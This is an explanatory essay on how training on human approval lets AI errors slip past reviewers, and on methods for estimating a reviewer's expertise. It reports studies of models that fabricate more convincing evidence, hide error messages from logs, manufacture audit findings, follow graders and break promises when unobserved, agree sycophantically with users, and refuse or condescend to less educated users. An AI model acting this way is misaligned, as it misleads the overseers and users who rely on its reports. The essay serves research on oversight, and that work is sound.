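Developers train language models, including those in these experiments, partly on people's judgements of which outputs are better. This training removes the errors those people notice and leaves many of the ones they miss, so whoever reviews the model's work later has fewer easy errors to catch.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half of them easy to spot and half hard. Reviewers catch 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 45 in total. If training removes nine-tenths of the easy errors and none of the hard ones, 55 errors remain and reviewers catch 9. The model now makes fewer errors, and fewer get past review (46 instead of 55). But the share that reviewers catch has fallen from 45% to 16%, and a reviewer who now rarely finds an error may conclude that few remain.

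In this example, training leaves the hidden errors in place but doesn't add any. In other cases, it can add new errors if reviewers score a convincing wrong answer higher than a plain correct one.

### How approval becomes a training signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, gives the three steps OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022:

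1. People write good answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. People compare answers from the model and pick the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the office manager is a rater comparing two answers to a question about sales tax. Answer A gives the correct rate in one plain sentence. Answer B gives last year's rate, with a neat table and a confident explanation. The manager values a correct rate at 3 points and the better presentation at 1.

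Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)), where v_A and v_B are the values the person assigns to the answers. Suppose B uses a wrong rate. A rater who notices the error gives A 3 points and B 1, and so picks A 88% of the time. A rater who can't tell which rate is right gives both answers the same credit for accuracy, which puts B one point ahead, so this rater picks A only 27% of the time.

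If 10% of raters notice the error in B, raters prefer A in 33% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score B about 0.7 points higher than A. Hiring more raters with the same knowledge makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. About 38% of raters would have to notice the error for A to be preferred in more than half of comparisons.

The third step exaggerates the preference. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. If training works perfectly, it multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.2, a model that started out giving A and B equally often would give B 97% of the time after training, even though raters chose A a third of the time.

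### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the questions, 35 people recruited online had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the code was correct, and could run their own tests.

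The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
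| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Reviewers' decisions before and after RLHF. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.*

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, reviewers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The reviewers had not become lazier. People used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds instead of 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was correct instead, the models were right more often and their wrong outputs misled people far less, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem.

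When answering the questions, the trained model still invented evidence, but the evidence was more believable. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

The programming result needs more careful interpretation because the training did not use human approval. Wen and colleagues had too few judgements of code to build a reward model. They observed that their programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This rule's verdicts correlated with a programmer's almost as closely as another programmer's did (0.59 versus 0.63).

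Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test a reviewer wrote, even though training had never used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the dataset's own tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the reviewer's first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on testing.

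Developers often discover a bad reward by reading a few outputs, but that won't work well if the surviving errors are ones that readers miss. Software may miss them too. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified bad code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but on their own model it was little better than guessing.

Both models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Wen and colleagues used short time limits as a stand-in for difficulty. All the reviewers could read English or Python well, and the experiment did not compare more capable reviewers with less capable ones. It therefore shows that training can exploit what reviewers overlook, but it does not show how much worse this gets when reviewers lack the knowledge to see the error.

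### Hiding failures and explaining too much

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when a reviewer sees only part of what an AI did. The AI produces a sequence of events *s* with true value G(*s*). The reviewer sees a trace of those events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. G_obs(*s*) is the value the reviewer expects, given that trace. RLHF trains the AI to maximise the average of G_obs instead of G.

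Two kinds of error separate these averages. The overestimation error, E⁺, is how far G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻, is how far G exceeds G_obs, or zero. If J is the average true value of a way of behaving and J_obs its average apparent value, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

with both errors averaged too. Compared with the behaviour that is truly best, an AI shows

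- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so it looks better because the reviewer overrates it more;
- *overjustification* if E⁻ and J are both lower, so it gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

Assuming that the same events always leave the same trace, Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF prefers some other behaviour to the best one, that behaviour must show at least one of these failures. The preferred behaviour has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which means that E⁺ is higher, E⁻ is lower, or both.

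Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs graphics software and can discard error messages before they reach the log. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, or −6 if the agent also hides the error, and not trying is worth 0. Suppose also that a reviewer who sees an empty log thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The reviewer values the empty log at −0.6, far better than the −5 for an honest error message. Hiding a failure gets a better rating than reporting it as long as the reviewer thinks the chance that an empty log means a hidden failure is below about 83%. This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

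In the overjustification example, the agent installs a Python package. The normal log shows an error if installation fails and nothing if it succeeds, but the agent can choose a long log instead. Suppose installation works 90% of the time. A success is worth 5, or 4 if the user has to put up with the long log, and a failure or no attempt is worth 0. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that an empty log means success.

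| Agent's choice | True value | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Install with the normal log | 4.5 | 4.5*p* |
| Install with the long log | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Don't install | 0 | 5*p* |

When the reviewer's *p* is below 0.72, the long log scores highest, which is overjustification. With a more trusting reviewer, installing nothing scores highest. The normal log is the best choice, but it doesn't score highest at any level of trust. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, which used different values, the agent chose the long log when *p* was 0.1 and skipped the installation when it was 0.9.

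A reviewer who sees everything but understands only some of it has much the same problem, since secure and insecure database code look identical to the office manager. The remedy is different. A complete log would help Lang's reviewer, but the manager could read every line of the code and still not know who can open the customer table. More detail may make the review worse if it takes up time the manager could have spent on the layout.

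If developers knew what a reviewer believed on seeing each trace, they could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the agent found the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But sometimes the feedback doesn't contain the missing information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the reviewer would mind that. Reviewers' beliefs also differ, and people seldom have a definite belief about everything that could have happened on a computer.

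### Siding with the grader

Training has changed a lot since 2022. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on about a million simulated tasks, which on balance now takes more computing power than the initial training on text. A program that checks the result, a reward model or another language model may score the work. Fatigue doesn't affect these graders, but like human reviewers, they make errors they can't detect.

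Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, encountered this problem when they trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Their first two rewards scored each investigation separately, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. To keep false alarms low, they also had to train the auditor on some targets with no hidden bad behaviour.

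A model could learn a separate trick for each grader, or it could learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence of the general strategy. They wrote fictional articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of Python code while users or developers prefer the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on versions with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses the style its graders reward 80% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the *grader gap* is 50 points, meaning that the model tends to follow the grader.

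They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed fairly close to zero. The method seems to measure what it should, since the gap on one coding style rose from 33 points to 86 when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a different model to exploit its rewards.

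The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but could then finish the task only by breaking that promise. A model that keeps such promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty may break them when it expects no grader to notice.

These experiments changed the model's expectations about what graders want but not about what they can detect, so they don't show that models do careless tax calculations for people who know nothing about tax. But a model that adapts to graders' preferences could plausibly also learn to adapt to their blind spots, since both raise its score.

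Training can spread a habit that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which a trait becomes more common if it correlates with reward. Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and raters approve 70% of those and 50% of the rest. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to their approval, the confident share rises to 58% after one round and 84% after five, whether or not confident answers are more often right. In experiments on small language models, the equation tracked such changes very well. A trait that no output showed at the start could not spread.

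Varied training may favour a general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards, because that habit works on every task, while a trick for fooling one coding test is useless on a medical question. The toy model in *Physics of RL* therefore implies that such reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more diverse. This is worrying because developers have good reasons to vary the tasks, but a toy model can't show how strong the effect is in real training. Measurements may help to settle such questions, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

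### Novices and a chatbot that agrees with them

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is the best-known result of training on approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), the company blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check.

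Bo and colleagues tested how such agreement affects people who are still learning a subject. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty models, each with four planted errors, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it. Each student used two chatbots built on GPT-4.1, one that agreed with the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong and one that corrected them.

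Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot, and their models performed significantly worse. The students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with that chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. Yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

If a developer had used the equal ratings as a reward in training, the model would have received almost no extra reward for correcting anyone, and a small preference for a friendlier tone could have determined what it learned. An instructor watching the same conversations could have given ratings that rewarded correction.

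However, the experiment exaggerates the contrast between real chatbots. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic, and gave both a list of the student's misconceptions from another model with access to the solutions. Ordinarily, even a non-sycophantic chatbot would have to identify the misconceptions without such a list.

### Training for checkability

Developers could instead reward a model for work that a weaker checker can judge correctly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school-level maths problems.

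In one experiment, a model trained only to get the right answer became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on. So training a model with even a perfect check of the final answer can produce work that people struggle to review, because the model isn't rewarded for clarity.

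Their alternative uses a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. The prover plays two roles. The helpful prover tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover tries to write wrong ones that it accepts. Each round works like this:

1. The researchers train the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score right ones higher.
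2. They train the prover with reinforcement learning. In either role, it earns most for solutions that fit the role and that the verifier finds convincing.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting points and begin again.

The verifier has to learn what makes a solution wrong, because the sneaky prover exploits any superficial cue the verifier relies on. Training aims for both *completeness*, which means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and *soundness*, which means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both conditions can hold, though real training only approximates this.

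Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often. The researchers were surprised that training against a small model also made solutions easier for people to judge.

The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot with possible design flaws. The training therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading reviewers. That model could be useful for testing reviewers, but the helpful prover's clearer writing does not protect them against a model with other aims.

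The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss of accuracy known as the *legibility tax*. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how much the review improves. Suppose the most accurate model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer who never rejects a correct answer catches 20% of its errors. About 8% of the approved answers are wrong. If a more checkable model is right only 80% of the time, the reviewer has to catch about 64% of its errors to keep the share of wrong answers among those approved the same. Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for the reader.

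The human results also reflect the reviewers' lack of time more than a lack of competence. Most adults could check school maths with a few more minutes. The researchers had the correct answers to train on, and such answers are much harder to get for a privacy notice.

### Checkable by whom

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability relative to a particular verifier, and their results depended on the verifier's size. Training worked similarly with verifiers from about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train them. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard for people to follow. They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases, but a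 solution that suits a very capable checker may well leave out steps that a person needs.

A small language model is also an odd substitute for a person at work, because it has a little knowledge of almost everything, whereas the office manager knows form layouts well and tax hardly at all. A tax calculation written for the model might use the word "nexus", the connection with a state that obliges a business to collect its sales tax. The term probably appears many times in the model's training text, but the manager may never have seen it. A better version for the manager would state the rate, the date it took effect and where the tax authority publishes it, so that the manager only has to compare two numbers. This would expose an outdated rate but not a product that should have been exempt. A bookkeeper who wanted to check the exemption might need more detail than the manager's version gives.

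Clear writing can also make a reviewer more willing to accept correct work without making them better at rejecting errors, which improves completeness but not soundness. Any test of whether a text suits the manager therefore has to include wrong versions written just as clearly.

To train a model for this manager, a developer would need a verifier that catches and misses the same errors as the manager. That verifier would probably still be unable to check some parts of the work, however well the model explained them. In Kirchner's game, the prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier and gets no reward for telling the manager to ask a bookkeeper.

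## Estimating what a reviewer knows

To tell the office manager that the tax calculation needs a bookkeeper, an AI would have to judge that this manager can't check it. Several systems already estimate how much a user knows, mostly so that a chatbot can adapt its wording. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) says that novices may prefer step-by-step instructions, while experts may prefer a short explanation with more jargon.

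Some of these systems produce estimates close to people's ratings of their own knowledge. But their developers checked the estimates against self-ratings, assigned roles or another model's labels, not against the errors a person caught or missed.

### How Copilot pitched its answers

Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, studied 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo to give each conversation three ratings from novice to expert. It rated the user's expertise from the user's messages alone. It then rated the expertise of Copilot's answers, and estimated the expertise of the person they were written for, from Copilot's messages alone.

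| Level | User | Answers | Reader the answers seemed written for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 63.9% | 17.3% | 25.7% |
| Beginner | 12.6% | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| Intermediate | 16.7% | 1.7% | 37.2% |
| Proficient | 5.2% | 34.9% | 21.3% |
| Expert | 1.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |

The user had less expertise than the answers showed in 80.1% of conversations, as one would expect when people ask about things they don't know. The answers seemed to be written for someone more expert than the user in 57.4% of conversations and for someone less expert in 4.2%.

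The labels don't show that Copilot overestimated more than half of its users, because GPT-4-Turbo based them only on the text of the answers. A chatbot could estimate a user's level correctly and still write at a higher level by default.

The labels may also underestimate users' expertise. The labelling instructions describe a novice as someone who may ask vague or general questions, but experts in a hurry ask those too. Three of the researchers labelled 150 conversations by hand to check the method. They used only three levels because they found five very hard to tell apart, and they agreed with the model's labels at least 70% of the time.

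Satisfaction, which a model also estimated from the conversations, was generally higher when the answers were proficient or expert, whatever the user's own level. It was lower when users knew more than the answers showed, but only on complex tasks. These are correlations across conversations, so other differences between the conversations could explain them.

A reviewer's satisfaction with the work is a poor guide to whether they can check it. A novice may like an expert-level tax calculation because it looks expert, but be no better able to find the wrong rate in it. Users also wrote more when the answers were close to their own level. They may have been questioning those answers more carefully, which would help a reviewer, or they may just have needed more attempts to get what they wanted.

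### Guessing from wording and typing

In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) tried to estimate a person's expertise separately for each question they ask. They had 40 students use a chatbot to investigate one topic each in chemistry, computer science and business. Before sending each question, the students rated their expertise in it on a five-level scale. The study collected 1,270 questions and a record of every key press.

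ExPerT gives a language model the wording of the question and a summary of how the student typed each word, including pauses between keys, speed and number of corrections. It also gives the model ten other questions from the same student, with the student's own ratings. The model's estimates were off by 0.398 levels on average, compared with 1.162 for the best earlier method that Park and colleagues tested.

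That comparison makes ExPerT look better than it should. The students rated 651 of their questions as novice, 245 as beginner, 209 as intermediate, 120 as proficient and 45 as expert. A program that always guessed "novice" would therefore have an average error of

(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 ≈ 0.95.

The best earlier method did worse than a constant guess, which ignores the input. ExPerT's error is about 58% lower than the constant guess's, which is still a substantial improvement.

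Typing data contributed fairly little to the accuracy of the estimates. With only the wording and the ten examples, the error was 0.488. The examples probably accounted for much of the accuracy, because ExPerT instructs the model to start from the level the student usually reports and normally to move at most one level. A rule that repeated a student's usual rating for the subject might have done nearly as well, but Park and colleagues did not include one in their comparisons.

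The estimates were worse when the ten examples came from other students, which is closer to the situation of a new user. The office manager has probably not rated their own knowledge of tax ten times, and a system that had those ratings would have little need to estimate it.

Two of the questions show why the task is hard. A computer science student who claimed expert knowledge asked the chatbot to tell them everything about two ways of scheduling processes. The model labelled this student a novice from the wording alone, because a request for "everything" sounds like a beginner's. The student typed the technical terms smoothly, which helped correct the mistake. But a beginner in chemistry also typed smoothly, and the model labelled that student proficient from typing alone.

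Park and colleagues also ran the labelling instructions from the Copilot study on their students' questions. The average error was 1.307, and most predictions clustered at the intermediate level. The comparison with 0.95 isn't exact, because they scored this method against a student's combined ratings for a whole session. The result is still a good reason to treat the Copilot percentages as rough.

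Typing would probably be less informative at work than in the study, where the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. An office manager may well paste in an error message or a paragraph from a contract. Typing rhythm also changes with tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and recording it raises privacy concerns.

Students preferred answers adapted to their level. When 16 of them returned to rate new answers to their old questions, they gave an average of 3.59 out of 5 to ordinary answers, 4.01 to answers adapted to their self-rating and 3.98 to answers adapted to ExPerT's estimate. This is better evidence about preferences than the Copilot correlations, because the same students compared answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. The ratings don't show whether students could find errors in the answers they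 preferred.

### Asking the user

A system could also ask the reviewer how much they know. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, argue that it has to, because guesses based on a single question from the user are unreliable. They gave GPT-4o exam questions as if a user had asked them, and had it estimate the user's level five times for each. Agreement among its estimates was 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On the second set, it chose "unknown" 83% of the time.

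Cao and Huang treat "unknown" as a failure, but it seems like the best answer here, because an exam question contains almost no information about who is asking it. A high consistency score also doesn't show accuracy, since a program that always answered "novice" would score 100.

Their own system, PASSING, asks the user an average of 1.2 questions before it answers. It works roughly like this:

1. It drafts an answer and maps the concepts a person would need in order to understand it.
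2. It chooses what to ask about, then how to phrase the question so that the user is willing to reply.
3. It records what the reply reveals, such as which facts the user knows and whether they can apply them.
4. It either asks again or estimates the user's level on a five-step scale from novice to expert.

PASSING learned its questioning strategies by practising on simulated users. Each user knew only the concepts suited to an assigned level, and some refused to answer badly phrased questions.

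PASSING identified the right level for new simulated users 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. With people it was right 56% to 77% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the people were ten graduate students in computer science and AI who pretended to be at assigned levels. They had a guide to how someone at each level thinks and a list of the concepts they were supposed to know.

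A student playing a novice knows exactly what to leave out. A real novice might say they understand sales tax because they have charged it for years, without knowing that the rate can depend on where the customer lives. The results therefore show that PASSING can recognise a role, but it could do much worse with people who misjudge what they know.

Asking is still promising, because the questions can be about the work itself. An AI could ask the office manager how they would find out which tax rate applies to an order. If the manager can answer, they can probably check the rate. Otherwise, they should probably send it to a bookkeeper. The main drawback is that answering questions takes patience. At 1.2 questions per part, a delivery with fifty parts would need sixty questions, unless the system grouped similar parts.

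Tools for building software already have long conversations with people like the office manager. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (Gallaba, Arabat and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignMind, which asks users what they want and turns the replies into a list of requirements. After each message, a component labels the user a novice, intermediate or expert so that the system can avoid confusing jargon. In the paper's running example, a user who asks for an app with detailed weather forecasts is labeled a novice, though an experienced developer could have made the same request. Gallaba and colleagues tested AlignMind on 150 simulated conversations and scored the requirements it produced, but did not measure the accuracy of the labels.

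### Reading a model's internal estimate

A chatbot may also form an estimate of the user that never appears in its text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such an estimate inside Llama 2 Chat, Meta's open model with 13 billion parameters. They used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

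They needed conversations with users whose traits were known, so they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status and write the conversations. They added the unfinished sentence "I think the education level of this user is" to each conversation and trained the probe on the model's internal state at that point. The best probe identified which of three education levels the user had in 96% of new conversations.

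Chen and colleagues then changed the model's internal state to match a different kind of user. For each of 30 questions, GPT-4 correctly identified which answer came from a model set to a college-educated user and which came from one set to a user with little schooling. This shows that a model's internal estimate of the user affects what it writes, which the Copilot labels could not show.

The 96% probably overstates how well a probe would work with real people. A language model that plays someone with little schooling may rely on stereotypes, which the probe could learn to recognise. When GPT-4 read the same conversations, it couldn't determine the user's education level unless someone had stated it.

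Education is also too coarse a measure for deciding who should check what. A surgeon and a tax lawyer both have degrees, but neither should approve the other's work. Researchers could train a probe to predict whether a user can check access rules or tax rates, but they would need conversations with people whose detection rates they had already measured, and they might then use those measurements directly.

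### Misjudging what people find hard

The system must estimate both a reviewer's level and which parts of the output are hard for someone at that level. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that students had answered. The models saw each question with its correct answer. The researchers then measured the correlation between the models' ranking of the questions and the students' results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

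| Exam | Questions | Average model | GPT-5 | Hardest third that nearly all models solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 32% |

*The last column gives the share of the questions students found hardest that more than 90% of the models answered correctly.*

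The average across all four exams was 0.28. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a typical model shown two questions would pick the one students find harder about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5's average of 0.34 corresponds to about 62%. Larger and more capable models did not reliably do better in this comparison, and GPT-4.1 had the best average, at 0.44. Newer models may do better.

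Advanced models also tended to rate questions as easier than students found them. An AI that made the same mistake about a reviewer would mark too few parts of its output as needing an expert.

The last column suggests one reason. When a model can answer nearly everything in a subject, its own failures reveal little about where people struggle. The models were also poor at predicting which questions they themselves would get wrong.

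When Li and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer the medical questions as a weak student, its accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%. So a developer probably can't simulate the office manager just by telling a capable model to review the work as someone who knows little about tax. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty estimates across several imagined student levels did raise their correlation from 0.34 to 0.47, but Li and colleagues attribute this to averaging out random variation, not to successful imitation of students.

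A panel of models may not solve the problem either, because the models agreed with each other more than with the students. If they all underestimate the difficulty of the same questions, a vote will repeat the error.

These results concern the ability to answer exam questions, but a flagging system needs to estimate the closely related ability to check answers. A reviewer who can't work out a tax rate may still be able to confirm it easily on the tax authority's website. The results also concern the average student, whereas a mismatch depends on the difference between one reviewer and a suitable expert.

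### Evidence from past work

Scientific conferences have a similar problem when they assign thousands of submissions to reviewers. Many use software that compares the text of each submission with the papers a reviewer has written. An advantage of this evidence of expertise is that it doesn't depend on how someone phrases a question to a chatbot.

Stelmakh, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *A Gold Standard Dataset for the Reviewer Assignment Problem*, tested several of these algorithms against 477 ratings from 58 researchers, who rated their own expertise in reviewing papers they had already read. When choosing which of two papers better matched a researcher's expertise, the algorithms had error rates of 12% to 30% in easy cases and 36% to 43% in hard ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50% in either case.

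Publications help to find a broadly suitable reviewer but are much less useful for finer distinctions. They may be enough to tell a bookkeeper from an office manager, but they would be less helpful for deciding which of two accountants knows the rules on digital products.

Most employees have no publications, but a firm could look at other records, such as job titles, qualifications, or the documents a person has written and corrected. Past approvals are much weaker evidence. An office manager's approval of forty tax calculations shows competence only if someone later checked the calculations and found few errors that the manager had missed. An AI that counted those approvals as experience would raise its estimate of the manager's competence each time the manager signed something without understanding it.

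Stelmakh and colleagues relied on self-ratings, as Park and colleagues did. An expert on a paper's subject may still overlook a mistake in its proof.

### Sounding expert and catching errors

All these methods estimate something related to a reviewer's competence, but what matters here is the share of errors the reviewer would catch. People can use the right terms because they copied them from an earlier answer. Others can check something they would struggle to discuss, as when the manager logs out and tries to open the customer table.

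An answer in Park and colleagues' experiment shows the difference. A student who rated themselves a novice asked for a simple explanation of molecular symmetry. The version written for a novice explained that a molecule is symmetric if it looks the same when rotated or reflected, and then said that the bent shape of a water molecule "slightly breaks the symmetry". This is wrong. Water has fewer symmetries than carbon dioxide, but the ones it has are exact. Its two hydrogen atoms mirror each other, and half a turn swaps them and leaves the molecule looking the same.

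A chemist would see the mistake at once, but the student could easily understand the sentence, like it and remember it. The ordinary answer contained much the same mistake, so adapting the explanation to the student didn't cause it. Estimating the student's level correctly improved the wording but didn't help the student find the mistake.

Estimates of expertise could still be useful if people with more expertise reliably caught more errors, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions far more often than inexperienced ones, but most of the self-rated experts who built attrition models missed the circular label, as did most of the novices. The only two people who noticed or deliberately avoided the label were data scientists. Occupation may therefore have been more informative than self-rating, though two people are too few to tell.

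Even when a system labels reviewers' expertise fairly accurately, people with the same label can differ widely in how many errors they catch. One tax expert might catch 80% of errors, while another, who is often in a hurry or tends to defer to the AI, catches only 30%.

Predicting directly whether a reviewer will catch an error would require records of real reviews in which someone knew where the errors were. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi came close with one clinician's X-ray readings, but had too little data for a reliable estimate. Tests with planted errors could supply better records. A developer could then check whether wording, job title or replies to questions predict which errors a person catches, and drop the signals that don't.

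### When people misjudge themselves

Self-ratings are the easiest estimate to collect, and they are informative. In Park and colleagues' experiment, students took a multiple-choice quiz marked out of nine after using the chatbot. In chemistry, those who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3, while self-rated novices averaged 5.1. Scores also rose with self-rated expertise in the other two subjects.

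But some students raised their ratings as a topic became familiar, and others lowered them when they met concepts they hadn't expected. So a rating given before someone has seen the difficult parts may be too high. The office manager may feel competent to approve a customer database because they have used one for years, and never learn that access rules exist.

Ratings also varied within a subject, depending on the subtopic and what a student had studied recently. A single label such as "good at business" would not reflect this variation. Asking about each kind of part in the output would be better, ideally by having the reviewer explain how they would check it.

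People may also have reasons to give a misleading answer. An employee has much more at stake than a student in an experiment, and may claim to understand the work in order to seem capable or to avoid the delay that admitting ignorance would cause.

### When the reviewer is someone else

Nearly all these systems estimate the expertise of the person typing, but someone else often approves the work. A software engineer may ask for a privacy notice and send it to the office manager to sign. If the AI judges expertise from the engineer's messages, it may write confidently about encryption and databases for a reader who understands neither. It may also underestimate the reviewer, as when a lawyer's assistant asks a simple question and the lawyer checks the resulting document.

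Estimating what a reviewer knows is harder for agents. A person may give an agent one short instruction and receive hundreds of files, so the agent has little text to judge that person's knowledge from. The instruction may also come from another AI agent, whose fluent technical wording contains no information about the people who will review the result.

The simplest remedy is for the AI to ask who will approve each part. A firm could also give the AI a list of reviewers and what each is qualified to check. The firm would need to update the list when people change jobs, but the list is likely to be more reliable than guessing from typing rhythm, and employees can see and correct it.

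### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

An AI that estimates what people know could use the estimate against them, even if nobody intended it to. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and the smallest Llama 3 model by putting short biographies of users before multiple-choice questions, 817 about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

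On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user than when there was no biography. They were also less accurate for users who spoke English as a second language. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and not statistically significant for GPT-4. Overall, accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

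Claude also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. It sometimes declined because the terminology seemed too technical for the person's background, though it gave other users the right answer. Refusing prevents someone from relying on work they can't check, but it also leaves them with nothing to take to an expert.

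The researchers suggest that training on human approval may be partly responsible. Raters with less expertise may reward answers that confirm their existing beliefs, so a model could learn to give such answers to people who resemble those raters. This is plausible given how approval training works, but the experiment didn't test it.

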